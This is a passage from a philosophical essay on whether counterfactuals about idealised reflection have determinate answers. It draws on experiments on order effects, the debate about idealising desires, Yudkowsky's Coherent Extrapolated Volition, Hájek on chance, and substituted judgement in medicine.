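If a clause required the founders to keep reflecting *until* their opinions stopped changing, we would have to consider worlds where their opinions did stop changing. If the actual founders would never have settled, the founders in those worlds either have different habits of thought or were interrupted. We would then be consulting people who differ from the signatories in whether their opinions settle, which is the difference that matters here.

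How likely such cycles are depends on how the founders reason. By a theorem of probability theory, someone who always conditionalizes must be certain in advance that her confidence in S will approach some limit as she learns more. That limit may be 0.5, however, in which case her confidence settles without her reaching a verdict. By contrast, Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that the method of reflective equilibrium, as philosophers usually describe it, allows a person to move back and forth between equilibria or stay undecided forever.

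### What happens when people see the same cases in a different order

These examples show that the way people reflect *can* change their conclusion. To test whether order does change the judgements of people with long training in moral reasoning, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair of scenarios, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Push case, someone saves them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, which kills the hiker. In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.

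Among the philosophers who saw a Push-type case first, 73% rated the two actions equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The order also seemed to affect which principles they endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 46% endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who saw Switch first. Philosophers who had just treated the two cases alike were apparently less willing to accept a principle that distinguishes them, much as one would expect under List's priority-to-the-past rule.

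The 2012 results left open whether more careful or more specialised philosophers would do better. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports a larger experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two boxcar cases, Switch and either Push or Drop, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

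The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first scenario, compared with 49.

| Cases compared | Rated equally when Switch came first | Rated equally when Switch came second |
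|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Most of the change came from Switch, which participants judged more harshly if they had already seen one of the other cases. Order effects were about as large among the philosophers as among everyone else. Telling participants to reflect made them less likely to rate the cases equally, but did not reduce the order effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases were no less affected by order. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. That group is too small to show that specialists are more affected than others.

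Wording mattered even more than order. Participants had to choose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Some versions described the options in terms of deaths and others in terms of lives saved, with equivalent numbers. In the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, but only 32% when it was about lives saved.

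The larger experiment did not reproduce the effect of order on principles. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 62% of those who saw it second. This failure is important for the founders' case because of an objection from Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood. They point out that people who answer after each scenario may learn something from the first that they use in judging the second. People who will eventually see everything could learn the same thing in either order, so we should ask what they think once they have seen it all. The question about principles avoids this objection because it came after both scenarios, but the effect of order on its answers is the one that was not reproduced.

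Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects that philosophers have usually met these cases before. They can be expected to remember their earlier answers instead of producing new ones, so it is hard to know what their responses measure. The finding about stable opinions partly answers this objection, but people may be poor judges of how stable their own opinions are. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, also defends the use of thought experiments, arguing that expertise with them depends on how one considers the scenarios. An online questionnaire may give experts little chance to use that expertise.

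Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later study that tested expert moral philosophers and laypeople for five other biases. The experts were susceptible to some of them, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Training may therefore reduce bias a little without eliminating it.

### Groups that start with the same material

Individual questionnaires cannot show what happens when people deliberate together. In a study reported in 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 twelve-person mock juries and let each jury deliberate. The juries did not all reach the same verdict. We cannot attribute all of the variation to how their discussions went, because the juries contained different people, and some had to be unanimous while others needed only a large majority.

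In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided some of these difficulties by using much larger groups. More than 14,000 people listened to unfamiliar songs online and could download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these participants at random among eight groups, each with its own download counts. The same song could become a hit in one group and not in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The experiment shows how early choices can influence later ones, but it did not test the effect of arguments, because participants did not exchange reasons.

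We want to know whether the founders themselves would have reached different verdicts if their discussion had gone differently. No experiment can make the same people deliberate twice from the same starting point, since they would remember the first discussion. We can only observe how similar groups behave.

### From fifteen seconds to unlimited reflection

The experiments are most relevant to modest clauses, such as one about what the founders would have concluded from a traveller's report at one of their meetings. They would have had ordinary minds and limited time, and the order of the traveller's remarks could well have influenced some of them.

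These findings are weaker evidence about unlimited reflection. A person who thinks for a minute and a half can't work through both orders, look for a principle that explains her reactions, and come back a month later. The founders could do all of this, and they could also learn about order effects and try to correct for them. Knowing about a bias may not be enough, since philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less subject to them. But nobody asked those philosophers to compare their answers under both descriptions and resolve any conflict, as we would expect the founders to do.

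If a founder discovered that she accepted S after one order and not-S after the other, she would still have to decide which reaction to trust. More time would help if one of them came from a mistake she could recognise, such as forgetting a relevant fact. It might not help if she found both Learning and Composition plausible. Sobel doubts that a person could experience many lives and then compare them neutrally. If Sobel is right, the decision is harder still, because some of the founders' reactions might depend on experiences that no single person could have together.

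The size of an order effect also matters less than where opinion stands to begin with. In the comparison of Push and Switch, changing the order shifted the share of people who rated the cases equally by 21 percentage points. An effect of that size would not change the outcome if 95% of the founders opposed a proposal in one order and 74% in the other, but it would reverse a majority vote if 60% favoured S in one order and 39% in the other. The founders could therefore reach the same verdict on the dog despite a good deal of bias, while a much smaller effect could change their verdict on the colony.

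## Does dependence on the procedure make the answer arbitrary?

The clause is not arbitrary just because founders who deliberated drunk might reach a different verdict from founders who deliberated sober. The founders wanted a sound verdict, and people reason badly when drunk, so an arbiter has good reason to imagine them sober. But she may have no good reason to imagine them considering Learning before Composition, or the reverse. If one order leads to S and the other to not-S, and nothing in the clause or the founders' values supports either order, then what happens to the colony depends on which order she picks, and the answer is arbitrary in that sense.

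Depending on the procedure therefore makes an answer arbitrary only when there is no reason to prefer one of the conflicting procedures. Philosophers have looked hard for such reasons, mostly to defend theories that explain a person's good by what she would want after some process of improvement, called idealisation.

### Enoch's challenge

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that these theorists cannot justify idealising anyone's desires at all, let alone in one particular way. His example of the watch suggests that he thinks idealising makes sense only where there is an independent truth to track, and these theorists deny that there is one. A theorist could avoid the problem by relying on the person's actual desires, but then drinking poison would be good for someone who mistook it for water.

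Enoch argues that idealising needs some motivation beyond giving the right results, because many different theories could be made to fit the same results. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it fully and trust their desires more afterwards. Enoch thinks this doesn't justify idealising either, because they are assuming, perhaps wrongly, that they are finding out about a value that exists anyway. He concedes that his argument has little force against someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many full-information theorists do this.

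Sobel also has a more direct answer. Researchers who want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry before each tasting, and vary the order so that toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can have good reasons for these steps without any prior view about which flavour should win. They are trying to get right what each flavour is like for her, which is an ordinary fact. On Sobel's view, idealising a person's desires has the same purpose. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, not the one she would really have.

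Enoch was not persuaded. He replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's answer does at least justify giving people accurate information.

However, Sobel's answer gives no reason to prefer one procedure over another when both inform people equally well. Toothpaste distorts the taster's impression of the flavour, so varying the order removes an error. But founders who watch the film of the colony before studying the diagram end up with the same accurate information as founders who do the reverse, so Sobel's reason for idealising favours neither order.

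### Three ways to choose a procedure

A reason to prefer one procedure could come from considerations independent of the person's attitudes, from her actual attitudes, or from the attitudes she would have after reflecting.

Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that suits everyone, whatever they care about. Someone who knows every fact has nothing left to learn about the world, and if there is no independent truth about value, she is not missing that either. But without such a truth, no fact determines what she should want for its own sake. If two things she wants for their own sake conflict, full information will help her understand the conflict better but will not resolve it for her.

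Theorists therefore tend to add further requirements, such as calm, empathy, or a preference for simple principles, and each of these needs a defence. Scientists may favour simple theories because simple theories have more often turned out to be true, but that is no reason to favour simple values if there is no truth for values to match. It is equally unclear why a person's calm desires should count for more than her passionate ones. Calling the passionate ones biased doesn't settle this, because a bias is normally a tendency to get things wrong, and on these theories there is nothing to get wrong until we have chosen the procedure.

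Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She could regard the novel as brainwashing or as a source of insight, but if she reads it, she will regard it as insight. One test for brainwashing is whether the method would work equally well for any message. By this test, the novel is not brainwashing if it persuades people through what it says about egoism. Love of one's home town does count as brainwashing by this test, because most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, yet few people want to give it up. Full information presumably includes the contents of every novel, so a theorist who wants to protect the altruist has to explain which information should be kept from her, and why.

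Another option is to let people use whatever procedure they already trust. If the founders always heard both sides and slept on important decisions, we could imagine them doing so for as long as they needed. This keeps the result connected to the founders, but people can disagree about procedures as much as about anything else. One community may have trusted its assembly and the other its elders. Telling them to use the best procedure for choosing a procedure would be like telling people who disagree about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system.

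Relying on actual attitudes also gives a person's views about reflection an authority that her other views lack. Someone may want a colleague to fail and also wish not to want this. Most of us would side with the wish, but she has both attitudes, and the theorist needs a reason to let one overrule the other. People also revise their views about reflection when they see where it leads. If the founders learned that their favourite method would extinguish their pity, they might reasonably keep the pity and reject the method. A theory that treats their preference for the method as final leaves no room for this. It would also have to accept the preferences of people who want to settle their opinions early and never hear another argument, even though the theory was supposed to give everyone full information.

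The claim that such people would choose a better procedure if they were better informed appeals to their idealised attitudes, so we have to say how we idealised them. If we used the procedure in question, our argument is circular.

Some procedures pass the test that people who went through them would be glad they had, but this test is very weak. Founders who considered Learning first would believe that the colony is sentient, so they would think their order had led them to the right answer. Founders who considered Composition first would think the same about their order. Even someone brainwashed by a kidnapper into caring only about paper clips could be grateful to the kidnapper for showing her how much paper clips matter.

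If we cannot use a procedure to justify itself, we might add a second one to check it. Suppose ten copies of each founder spend a thousand years examining every step of the original deliberation and reject any step they find mistaken. A hundred copies with a million years might find mistakes that the ten missed, and their work would need checking too. Anyone actually carrying out the reflection could stop when further checking was no longer worth the time and resources. A theorist defining the correct answer cannot stop for that reason, because her imagined founders have unlimited time and their checking uses no resources. Wherever she stops, a longer procedure might have given a different answer.

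Some sympathisers prefer small steps, with each improved version of a person choosing the next improvement. The early steps are easy to defend. A founder who is hungry, exhausted and frightened of losing her farm would be right to trust a version of herself who had eaten, slept and stopped worrying. After a few steps the obvious obstacles are gone, and she has to decide, for example, whether to weaken her pity or her loyalty. Different first steps may produce versions of her who would decide this differently, each approved by the version before it.

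### Many ideal selves

Idealisation makes it less likely that theories based on desire give definite answers more often than theories of objective value, even though a person can often tell which of two things she wants more. It removes some options, such as the poison, but adds others. In Sobel's example, someone has no desire for pineapple because she has never tried it, but would love it if she did. Each of us would love a great many things if we tried them, including whole careers and ways of life.

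A woman might care about her health, her friends and interesting work, but most about protecting the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a conservationist on a remote island, a climate scientist in a large city, or a banker who finances clean energy. She might also become a saboteur who blows up power stations and finds great fellowship and purpose in it. Someone who believes in objective value can rule out the saboteur's life because endangering people is wrong. A theorist who relies only on the woman's idealised desires cannot rule it out so easily, because that life also develops something she already cares about. Her ideal selves would give her conflicting advice, and the conservationist and the saboteur would be appalled by each other.

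We could give priority to the ideal self who differs least from the actual woman. But it is unclear whether to measure the difference by how many desires change, how strong they were, or how much else depended on them. Also, the reason for idealising was that her actual desires are often misinformed. If they are a poor guide to her good, it is odd to prefer an ideal self because its desires are similar to them.

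Alternatively, the ideal selves could vote. Suppose she has seven, and they rank three possible lives as follows.

| | Three selves | Two selves | Two selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Research station | Farm | Law |
| Second choice | Law | Law | Farm |
| Third choice | Farm | Research station | Research station |

If each self votes only for its first choice, the research station wins with three votes, although four of the seven rank it last. If each gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, law wins with nine points against six for each of the others. The theorist therefore has to choose a voting rule and decide how to count selves. If a farmer who grows apples and a farmer who grows pears count as two, farming gains a vote. Even if the theorist could justify one rule and one way of counting, the woman would have little hope of working out the result. She might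 also not want to follow it, particularly if the selves who agreed on law did so for incompatible reasons.

Another proposal lets the woman's actual self choose which ideal self to trust, much as a voter chooses a representative who will then use her own judgement. The woman should then do what that ideal self would want her to do. People already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a promotion because they dislike the person they would have to become.

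The proposal gives the final decision to the actual self, whose ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealising. This may seem perverse, but the proposal's defender can answer that idealising has already eliminated every option that rests on those faults. The remaining ideal selves are all fully informed and consistent, so letting her choose between them cannot bring the old mistakes back. She can still go wrong afterwards. If she chooses the lawyer and trains for years, her later ideal selves will take her training and commitment into account, and the farmer she could once have become may no longer be among them.

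This is a good answer for someone who is alive to choose, but the founders are dead. We could ask which of their ideal selves the founders *would* have trusted if they had met them all, but that is another counterfactual about reflection. Its antecedent is simpler in one respect, since the founders keep their actual minds. But they would still have to hear from the ideal selves in some order, and order can affect even experts' judgements. If their choice would have been indeterminate, the proposal does not settle which ideal self has authority over them.

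### Might all the procedures agree?

If all acceptable procedures converge on the same conclusion, the choice of an order, a voting rule or a stopping point makes no difference. For example, if the first ten copies of each founder, the next hundred and every later team of checkers all reached S, nobody would need to decide which team's conclusion was final.

The best reason to expect different procedures to converge is that there is a truth to find. Surveyors who measure a mountain by different methods agree because their measurements all depend on the same mountain. If sentience is an independent fact and long reflection is good at finding such facts, the founders might come to agree about the colony for the same reason. But then their agreement is only evidence of that fact, like a reading of Enoch's watch. A theorist who denies that there is such a fact needs another explanation of why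 different procedures would agree.

Shared psychology could provide a reason to expect agreement. The founders were all human, had similar upbringings, and pitied creatures that shrank from injury. This makes some conclusions very likely, such as that a dog can feel, and others very unlikely, such as that a teapot can. It gives less reason to expect agreement about cases where their shared attitudes conflict. The simulated agents diverged despite having the same intuitions and starting rules, which also suggests that similar starting points are not enough to ensure agreement.

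How much convergence we find also depends on which procedures we count as acceptable. The answer is determinate only if every acceptable procedure gives the same verdict, so admitting another procedure can make a determinate answer indeterminate, but never the reverse. A theorist can therefore get more convergence by accepting fewer procedures. She may legitimately exclude a procedure for a reason she could have given in advance, such as that the person reflecting would be drunk, but if she excludes it because it leads to the wrong verdict, she has created the convergence herself.

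Even if every procedure led to the same conclusion, that would not prove that we should defer to it. Suppose everyone who acquires full information eventually reads the novel that turns people into egoists, and nobody who reads it recovers. All the procedures then converge on egoism. Some people would take this as proof that egoism is right for them, while others would conclude that full information is dangerous and reject what it would have made them.

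Partial agreement is more likely than complete agreement and may be enough for many purposes. A person's ideal selves might disagree about whether she should be a lawyer or a farmer but all advise her not to eat bricks. Similarly, people who disagree about the best voting system can agree to reject one under which everybody loses.

### Vague subjects and vague theories

Full-information theorists can accept that some lives have no ranking and defend this by appeal to vagueness. A theory of what makes something a heap of sand should not say exactly how many grains a heap needs, because the concept of a heap is not that precise. If a person's good is also vague, a theory of it should be no more precise than that good is, even though a method for making decisions needs to give definite answers.

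This shows that a few indeterminate cases are no objection, but heaps differ from ideal selves. People who disagree about a medium-sized pile of sand still agree about large piles and single grains, and they agree that adding sand never makes a heap less of a heap. Wherever we draw the line, the piles near it are much alike, so it matters little that we could have drawn it elsewhere. The woman's ideal selves, however, recommend lives that have little in common, and each may be sure that the others are making a terrible mistake. If a theory counts all these lives as borderline cases of what is best for her, she learns very little from it about what is best for her.

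For the same reason, tolerance of vagueness is more convincing for some questions about the colony than for others. It would be reasonable to disregard the difference if some procedures led the founders to call the colony "barely sentient" and others led them to call it "not quite sentient", but not if some led them to think it was in agony and others led them to think it felt no more than a sponge does.

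### Acting only where the wishes agree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, faced a similar problem when he asked what a machine much more powerful than humanity should try to achieve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

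Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains one. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. Saying what Fred would want after years of education in subjects he has never heard of is much harder. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures of Fred would probably reach different conclusions, and he describes three problems that can arise in extrapolating a wish.

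- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. If Fred had a banana he would not want it, and if he had none he would complain.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual Fred. He would accept some wishes at once and others only after long argument, and some he could not understand at all.

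Spread covers both a verdict that nobody can predict and a verdict that nothing settles. These are quite different philosophically, but Yudkowsky's machine would respond to both by leaving options open. It would also consider how strong and consistent a preference is, not only how many people hold it. A strong and consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

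The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

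The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that one of the main problems with the proposal is that human values may not converge. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a nice place to live. In a later remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's page of the same name, he explains that "coherent" means the machine should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that all of them will agree.

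This makes the proposal more robust than a theory that needs an answer to every question. If the founders would have protected the dog under every acceptable procedure, an arbiter who followed Yudkowsky could protect it without choosing among those procedures. Yudkowsky's asymmetry would also support a cautious order to treat the colony gently, but not, for example, an order to breed more colonies for their own sake.

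Somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough, how far to discount a muddled wish, and why a "no" should count for more than a "yes". Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes about extrapolation to help settle these questions, but that brings back the difficulties of relying on either their actual or their idealised attitudes. Leaving options open is not always neutral either. If the colony can suffer, it goes on suffering while the arbiter waits, and if she orders the keepers to treat it gently in the meantime, she has given the neighbours most of what they asked for.

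### Agreeing to a coin toss

Arbitrariness damages a theory of value differently from how it damages an agreement. A theory that defines a person's good as what her informed self would want has to explain why she should care what that self wants. The explanation fails if another informed self has an equally good claim and wants the opposite. The theorist could choose between them by tossing a coin, but the woman who might become a lawyer or a farmer would have no reason to think that the chosen self wanted what was good for her.

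People can give a coin toss authority by agreeing to it. Two neighbours who both want the last plot of land may toss for it, and the loser cannot complain that heads had nothing to do with who deserved the plot. Both knew that, and they chose the toss because they preferred a quick and fair settlement to a long quarrel. Similarly, the founders could have agreed that an assembly would hear about a creature's behaviour first and its anatomy second, and then vote. The order might have been arbitrary, but their descendants could not object to it for that reason alone.

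The founders agreed to full information and unlimited reflection. If they assumed that all good reflection reaches the same conclusion, they thought they were deferring to good judgement. Suppose two patients agree to accept "the doctors' opinion", but the doctors are evenly divided. A friend who then picks one doctor by lot cannot say that the patients agreed to that way of choosing. Likewise, an arbiter who picks an order of reflection for the founders cannot say that they agreed to have the order picked for them.

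An arbitrary answer is also different from a missing one. When the two neighbours toss their coin, they get a result. If they never tossed the coin and agreed only to abide by how it would have landed, their consent would be just as real, but it would not give them a result. Consent can make up for the lack of a reason to prefer one procedure to another, but it cannot make it true that a procedure nobody specified or carried out would have ended in S.

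Consent also binds only the people who give it. The founders could decide what the two communities owed each other, but the colony did not agree to anything. A procedure that both communities had freely chosen might entitle the keepers to carry on as far as the neighbours were concerned, but if the colony can suffer, that would not make it any better off.

A person who chooses which ideal self to trust is almost making an agreement with herself, which may be why that proposal seems less arbitrary than a vote among her ideal selves. But she can release herself from such an agreement whenever she likes, while the keepers cannot because they made theirs with the neighbours.

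## Can such a clause be given an answer, or be used without one?

The two communities could agree to amend the founders' clause. They could count only the conclusions that every acceptable procedure would have produced, or ask what the founders would *probably* have concluded. They could describe the reflection so exactly that only one conclusion is possible. Or they could appoint living people to reflect, instead of asking what imaginary reflection would have produced.

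### Counting only what every procedure yields

Stalnaker used supervaluation for cases where several selection functions are equally good, and the communities could use it where several procedures are equally good. A claim about the founders' verdict would then be indeterminate unless every acceptable procedure gave it the same truth value.

Suppose the communities list twelve acceptable procedures. The founders hear about a creature's behaviour first, its anatomy first, or both side by side. They deliberate in one assembly or in small panels, then vote either on the premises, accepting whatever follows, or directly on the conclusion. Suppose, for now, that each procedure could have only one outcome.

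The communities ask whether a dog, a worm and the colony are sentient. All twelve procedures lead to the verdict that the dog is sentient. Nine lead to the same verdict on the worm, and the other three all begin with anatomy. The fourth procedure that begins with anatomy is among the nine, and in it the whole assembly votes on the premises. Only the six procedures that end with a vote on the premises lead to the verdict that the colony is sentient.

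With this list, the clause settles only the dog's case. The worm's nine procedures out of twelve count for no more than the colony's six, so the communities need a default rule for every creature the procedures disagree about. A rule that protects creatures in doubt would protect both the worm and the colony, and the opposite rule would protect neither. People rarely go to an arbiter about dogs, so the default rule would decide most disputes. The communities would have to choose it for their own reasons, because asking which default the founders would have chosen raises the original problem again.

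The results also depend on which procedures are on the list. In the last row of the table, the communities add a procedure that lets any founder veto a finding of sentience, and one founder always does.

| Acceptable procedures | Dog | Worm | Colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 of 12: sentient | 9 of 12: indeterminate | 6 of 12: indeterminate |
| Only the eight that do not begin with anatomy | 8 of 8: sentient | 8 of 8: sentient | 4 of 8: indeterminate |
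| Only the six that vote on premises | 6 of 6: sentient | 5 of 6: indeterminate | 6 of 6: sentient |
| Only the six that vote on the conclusion | 6 of 6: sentient | 4 of 6: indeterminate | 0 of 6: not sentient |
| All twelve, plus the veto | 12 of 13: indeterminate | 9 of 13: indeterminate | 6 of 13: indeterminate |

The neighbours would win the dispute over the colony if they could get votes on the conclusion removed from the list, and the keepers would win if they could get votes on premises removed. There are reasons for each kind of vote, as in the case of Anna, Ben and Clara, so the communities would probably quarrel over what belongs on the list. A long list is also risky, since one eccentric addition is enough to make even the dog's case indeterminate.

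The communities could protect the worm by requiring agreement among only three quarters of the procedures, but the result would then depend on how the procedures are divided. Suppose someone splits each procedure that begins with anatomy into two, according to whether the founders see whole organs or thin slices first, and this changes no verdict. Now only ten of sixteen procedures favour the worm, which is less than three quarters, so it loses its protection although nothing about the founders has changed. Requiring unanimity avoids this, because splitting a procedure into two that give the same verdict can't affect whether all the procedures agree.

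All this assumes that each procedure could end in only one way. If deliberation involves chance, a procedure might make a verdict very likely but not certain. On Hájek's view, it would then be false that the founders would have reached that verdict, even in the case of the dog.

### Asking what the founders would probably have concluded

The communities could instead protect a creature if the founders would *more likely than not* have judged it sentient. This wording avoids Hájek's argument from conjunction, because several claims can each be likely even if their conjunction is not.

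Suppose the founders would have had a 0.6 chance of judging each of three creatures sentient, independently of their verdicts on the other two. The clause protects all three. The chance that the founders would have judged all three sentient is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 0.216. These claims are consistent, but the arbiter has to accept that her rulings, taken together, are probably not the ones the founders would have made.

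She should also apply the test only to final verdicts. If the founders would have had a 0.6 chance of accepting each of two independent premises, and would have judged the colony sentient only if they accepted both, the chance of that verdict is 0.36. An arbiter who tested the premises separately would accept both and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

Moral philosophers face a similar choice between "would" and probability. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) discusses objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. You never went to the pub, so a consequentialist has to ask what the consequences *would* have been if you had. But even a slight delay can change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who exists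 for the rest of history. Hájek denies that there is any truth about who would have lived if you had gone to the pub, or how happy they would have been.

Determinism doesn't solve the problem, because "you went to the pub" leaves open exactly when you arrived, and a millisecond's difference might change the outcome. We could specify the millisecond, but nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond and not the next, so the act would no longer be one of your options. Hájek calls this the problem of clumsiness. He also points out that even a perfect description of your arrival would leave out the rest of the world, which also affects the outcome.

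He recommends that consequentialists stop using "would" and compare the expected values of acts. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its chance given the act. Suppose a psychopath could wire a fair coin to a doomsday device. It is not true that billions of people would die if he did, since the coin might land on the harmless side. But there would be an even chance that they die, and a theory based only on what would happen doesn't account for how wrong the act is.

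The communities could weigh the possible verdicts in the same way. A "more likely than not" standard treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Suppose instead that they think it five times as bad to deny protection if the founders' reflection ends in S as to grant it if the reflection ends in not-S. If the chance of S is *p*, the expected loss is 5*p* from denying protection and 1 − *p* from granting it, so they should protect the colony whenever *p* is above one sixth.

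Whichever threshold they choose, they need a value for *p*. Hájek thinks chances are much easier to work with than outcomes because chances are more stable. The chance of heads stays at one half no matter who tosses the coin or, within reason, how high it goes. We can also often compare expected values without knowing the numbers. For example, we know that leaving after rush hour shortens the expected time of a drive across a city.

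The founders' verdict on the dog has this kind of stability, since its chance is close to 1 under every sensible procedure, but their verdict on the colony may not. Suppose the chance of S is 0.9 if they vote on premises and 0.2 if they vote on the conclusion. If we give votes on premises a weight of *w*, the overall chance of S is

0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*.

The chance of S is above one half only if *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights, the chance is 0.55 and the neighbours win. If *w* is 0.4, the chance is 0.48 and the keepers win.

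If the question were about one of the founders' ordinary meetings, the minutes might show how often they voted in each way, and the arbiter could reasonably base *w* on that. But no minutes show how fully informed founders with unlimited time would have voted. The arbiter could give every procedure the same weight, but then the result would again depend on how finely she divided them. Hájek himself doubts the Principle of Indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. A more basic difficulty is that two procedures can be equally *acceptable* without being equally *likely*. It might be almost certain that the founders would have voted on the conclusion out of habit, even if a vote on the premises would have been just as acceptable.

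The arbiter could use a range of weights. If *w* could reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of S is between 0.41 and 0.62, so it is indeterminate whether S is more likely than not. Hájek accepts a similar result for people whose degrees of belief are imprecise, and says it is often indeterminate what is right by a person's own lights. Such indeterminacy seems acceptable for a moral theory, as long as the theory gives the right answers in easy cases. The arbiter would still need a default rule, but only for cases where the range of chances includes the threshold.

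Hájek has suggested that free acts may have no chances. In the 2024 paper he replies that we can still speak of chances *given* a free act. A coin has an even chance of landing heads given that you go to the pub, whether or not your going had a chance. This doesn't help if the founders' votes would have been free, because the arbiter needs the chance of the votes themselves.

### Writing the answer into the antecedent

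Hájek also accepts a plain "would" if the antecedent guarantees the consequent, so the communities might try to describe the founders' reflection in enough detail to guarantee a verdict. They could easily specify the order of evidence, the setting and the vote. That would narrow the twelve procedures to one, but it would not determine who spoke when, or which comparisons occurred to whom. As with the trip to the pub, describing one part of the scene precisely leaves out much of what affects the result. Even if determinism is true, to guarantee a verdict the communities would have to describe everything that could influence the people in the room.

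They could more easily replace deliberation with a rule. Suppose the amended clause lists five signs of sentience: learning from injury, guarding wounds, giving up food to avoid harm, seeking substances that dull pain, and having an organ of feeling. Suppose it also says that a creature counts as sentient if it shows at least three of them. The colony shows the first three, so it is true that if the founders had applied the list correctly, they would have found that the colony counts as sentient.

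A passing sailor would also have found that the colony counts as sentient if he had applied the list correctly, so the founders' pity, their standard of proof and their habits of debate no longer matter. If the keepers ask why three signs are enough, the neighbours can't answer by citing what the founders would have found. Had the list required four signs, the founders, applying it correctly, would have found that the colony does not count as sentient. The result has authority only if the communities had good reasons for requiring three signs, or if both agreed to the list.

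Any list also depends on what its drafters know. Suppose biologists later discover that many plants guard their wounds, and both communities come to think this sign worthless. If the clause tells us to imagine the founders applying the original list, they must still count guarding as a sign. If it lets them revise the list, they have to use their judgement again, and the antecedent no longer guarantees a verdict. A fixed list is also least reliable for unfamiliar creatures, the ones the founders' clause was meant to cover.

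### Asking people who exist

If the communities appoint an assembly and agree to accept its verdict, there will be a fact about what it concluded once it votes, and anyone can check it in the minutes. The arbiter won't need to rank possible worlds or weight procedures, because one procedure will actually have taken place. The communities will be bound by the assembly's actual verdict, even though a different order of witnesses might have reversed it.

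This means giving up the question of what the founders would have concluded. The members could read the founders' letters and try to decide in the same spirit, but their verdict would bind even if they misread the letters. A keeper could not appeal on the grounds that the founders would have decided differently.

The members would also have only today's knowledge and limited time, and some might have cousins who keep colonies. An assembly with equal numbers from each community could deadlock, and whoever chose an extra member to prevent this might be choosing the verdict. But an assembly of living people, unlike imaginary founders, could have half its members hear first about the colony's learning and the other half first about its unfeeling parts, which would give some indication of whether the order mattered. It could also meet again in ten years if biologists had learned more.

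A distinction from medical ethics helps explain where the assembly's authority comes from. An advance directive states how doctors should treat someone if she can no longer decide for herself. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that such directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one makes a decision, and doesn't just leave evidence of what she would have decided. The assembly's vote would also be a decision, whereas the founders' letters are only evidence. However, the patient decides about her own treatment, while the assembly's members are not the founders. If the founders' clause did not provide for an assembly, the assembly's authority has to come from a new agreement between the living communities.

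### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Doctors already rely on counterfactuals of this kind. Funer and Hempeler report that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision about their treatment when they need to. Many have no advance directive, or one too vague to help. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen if she had been able to.

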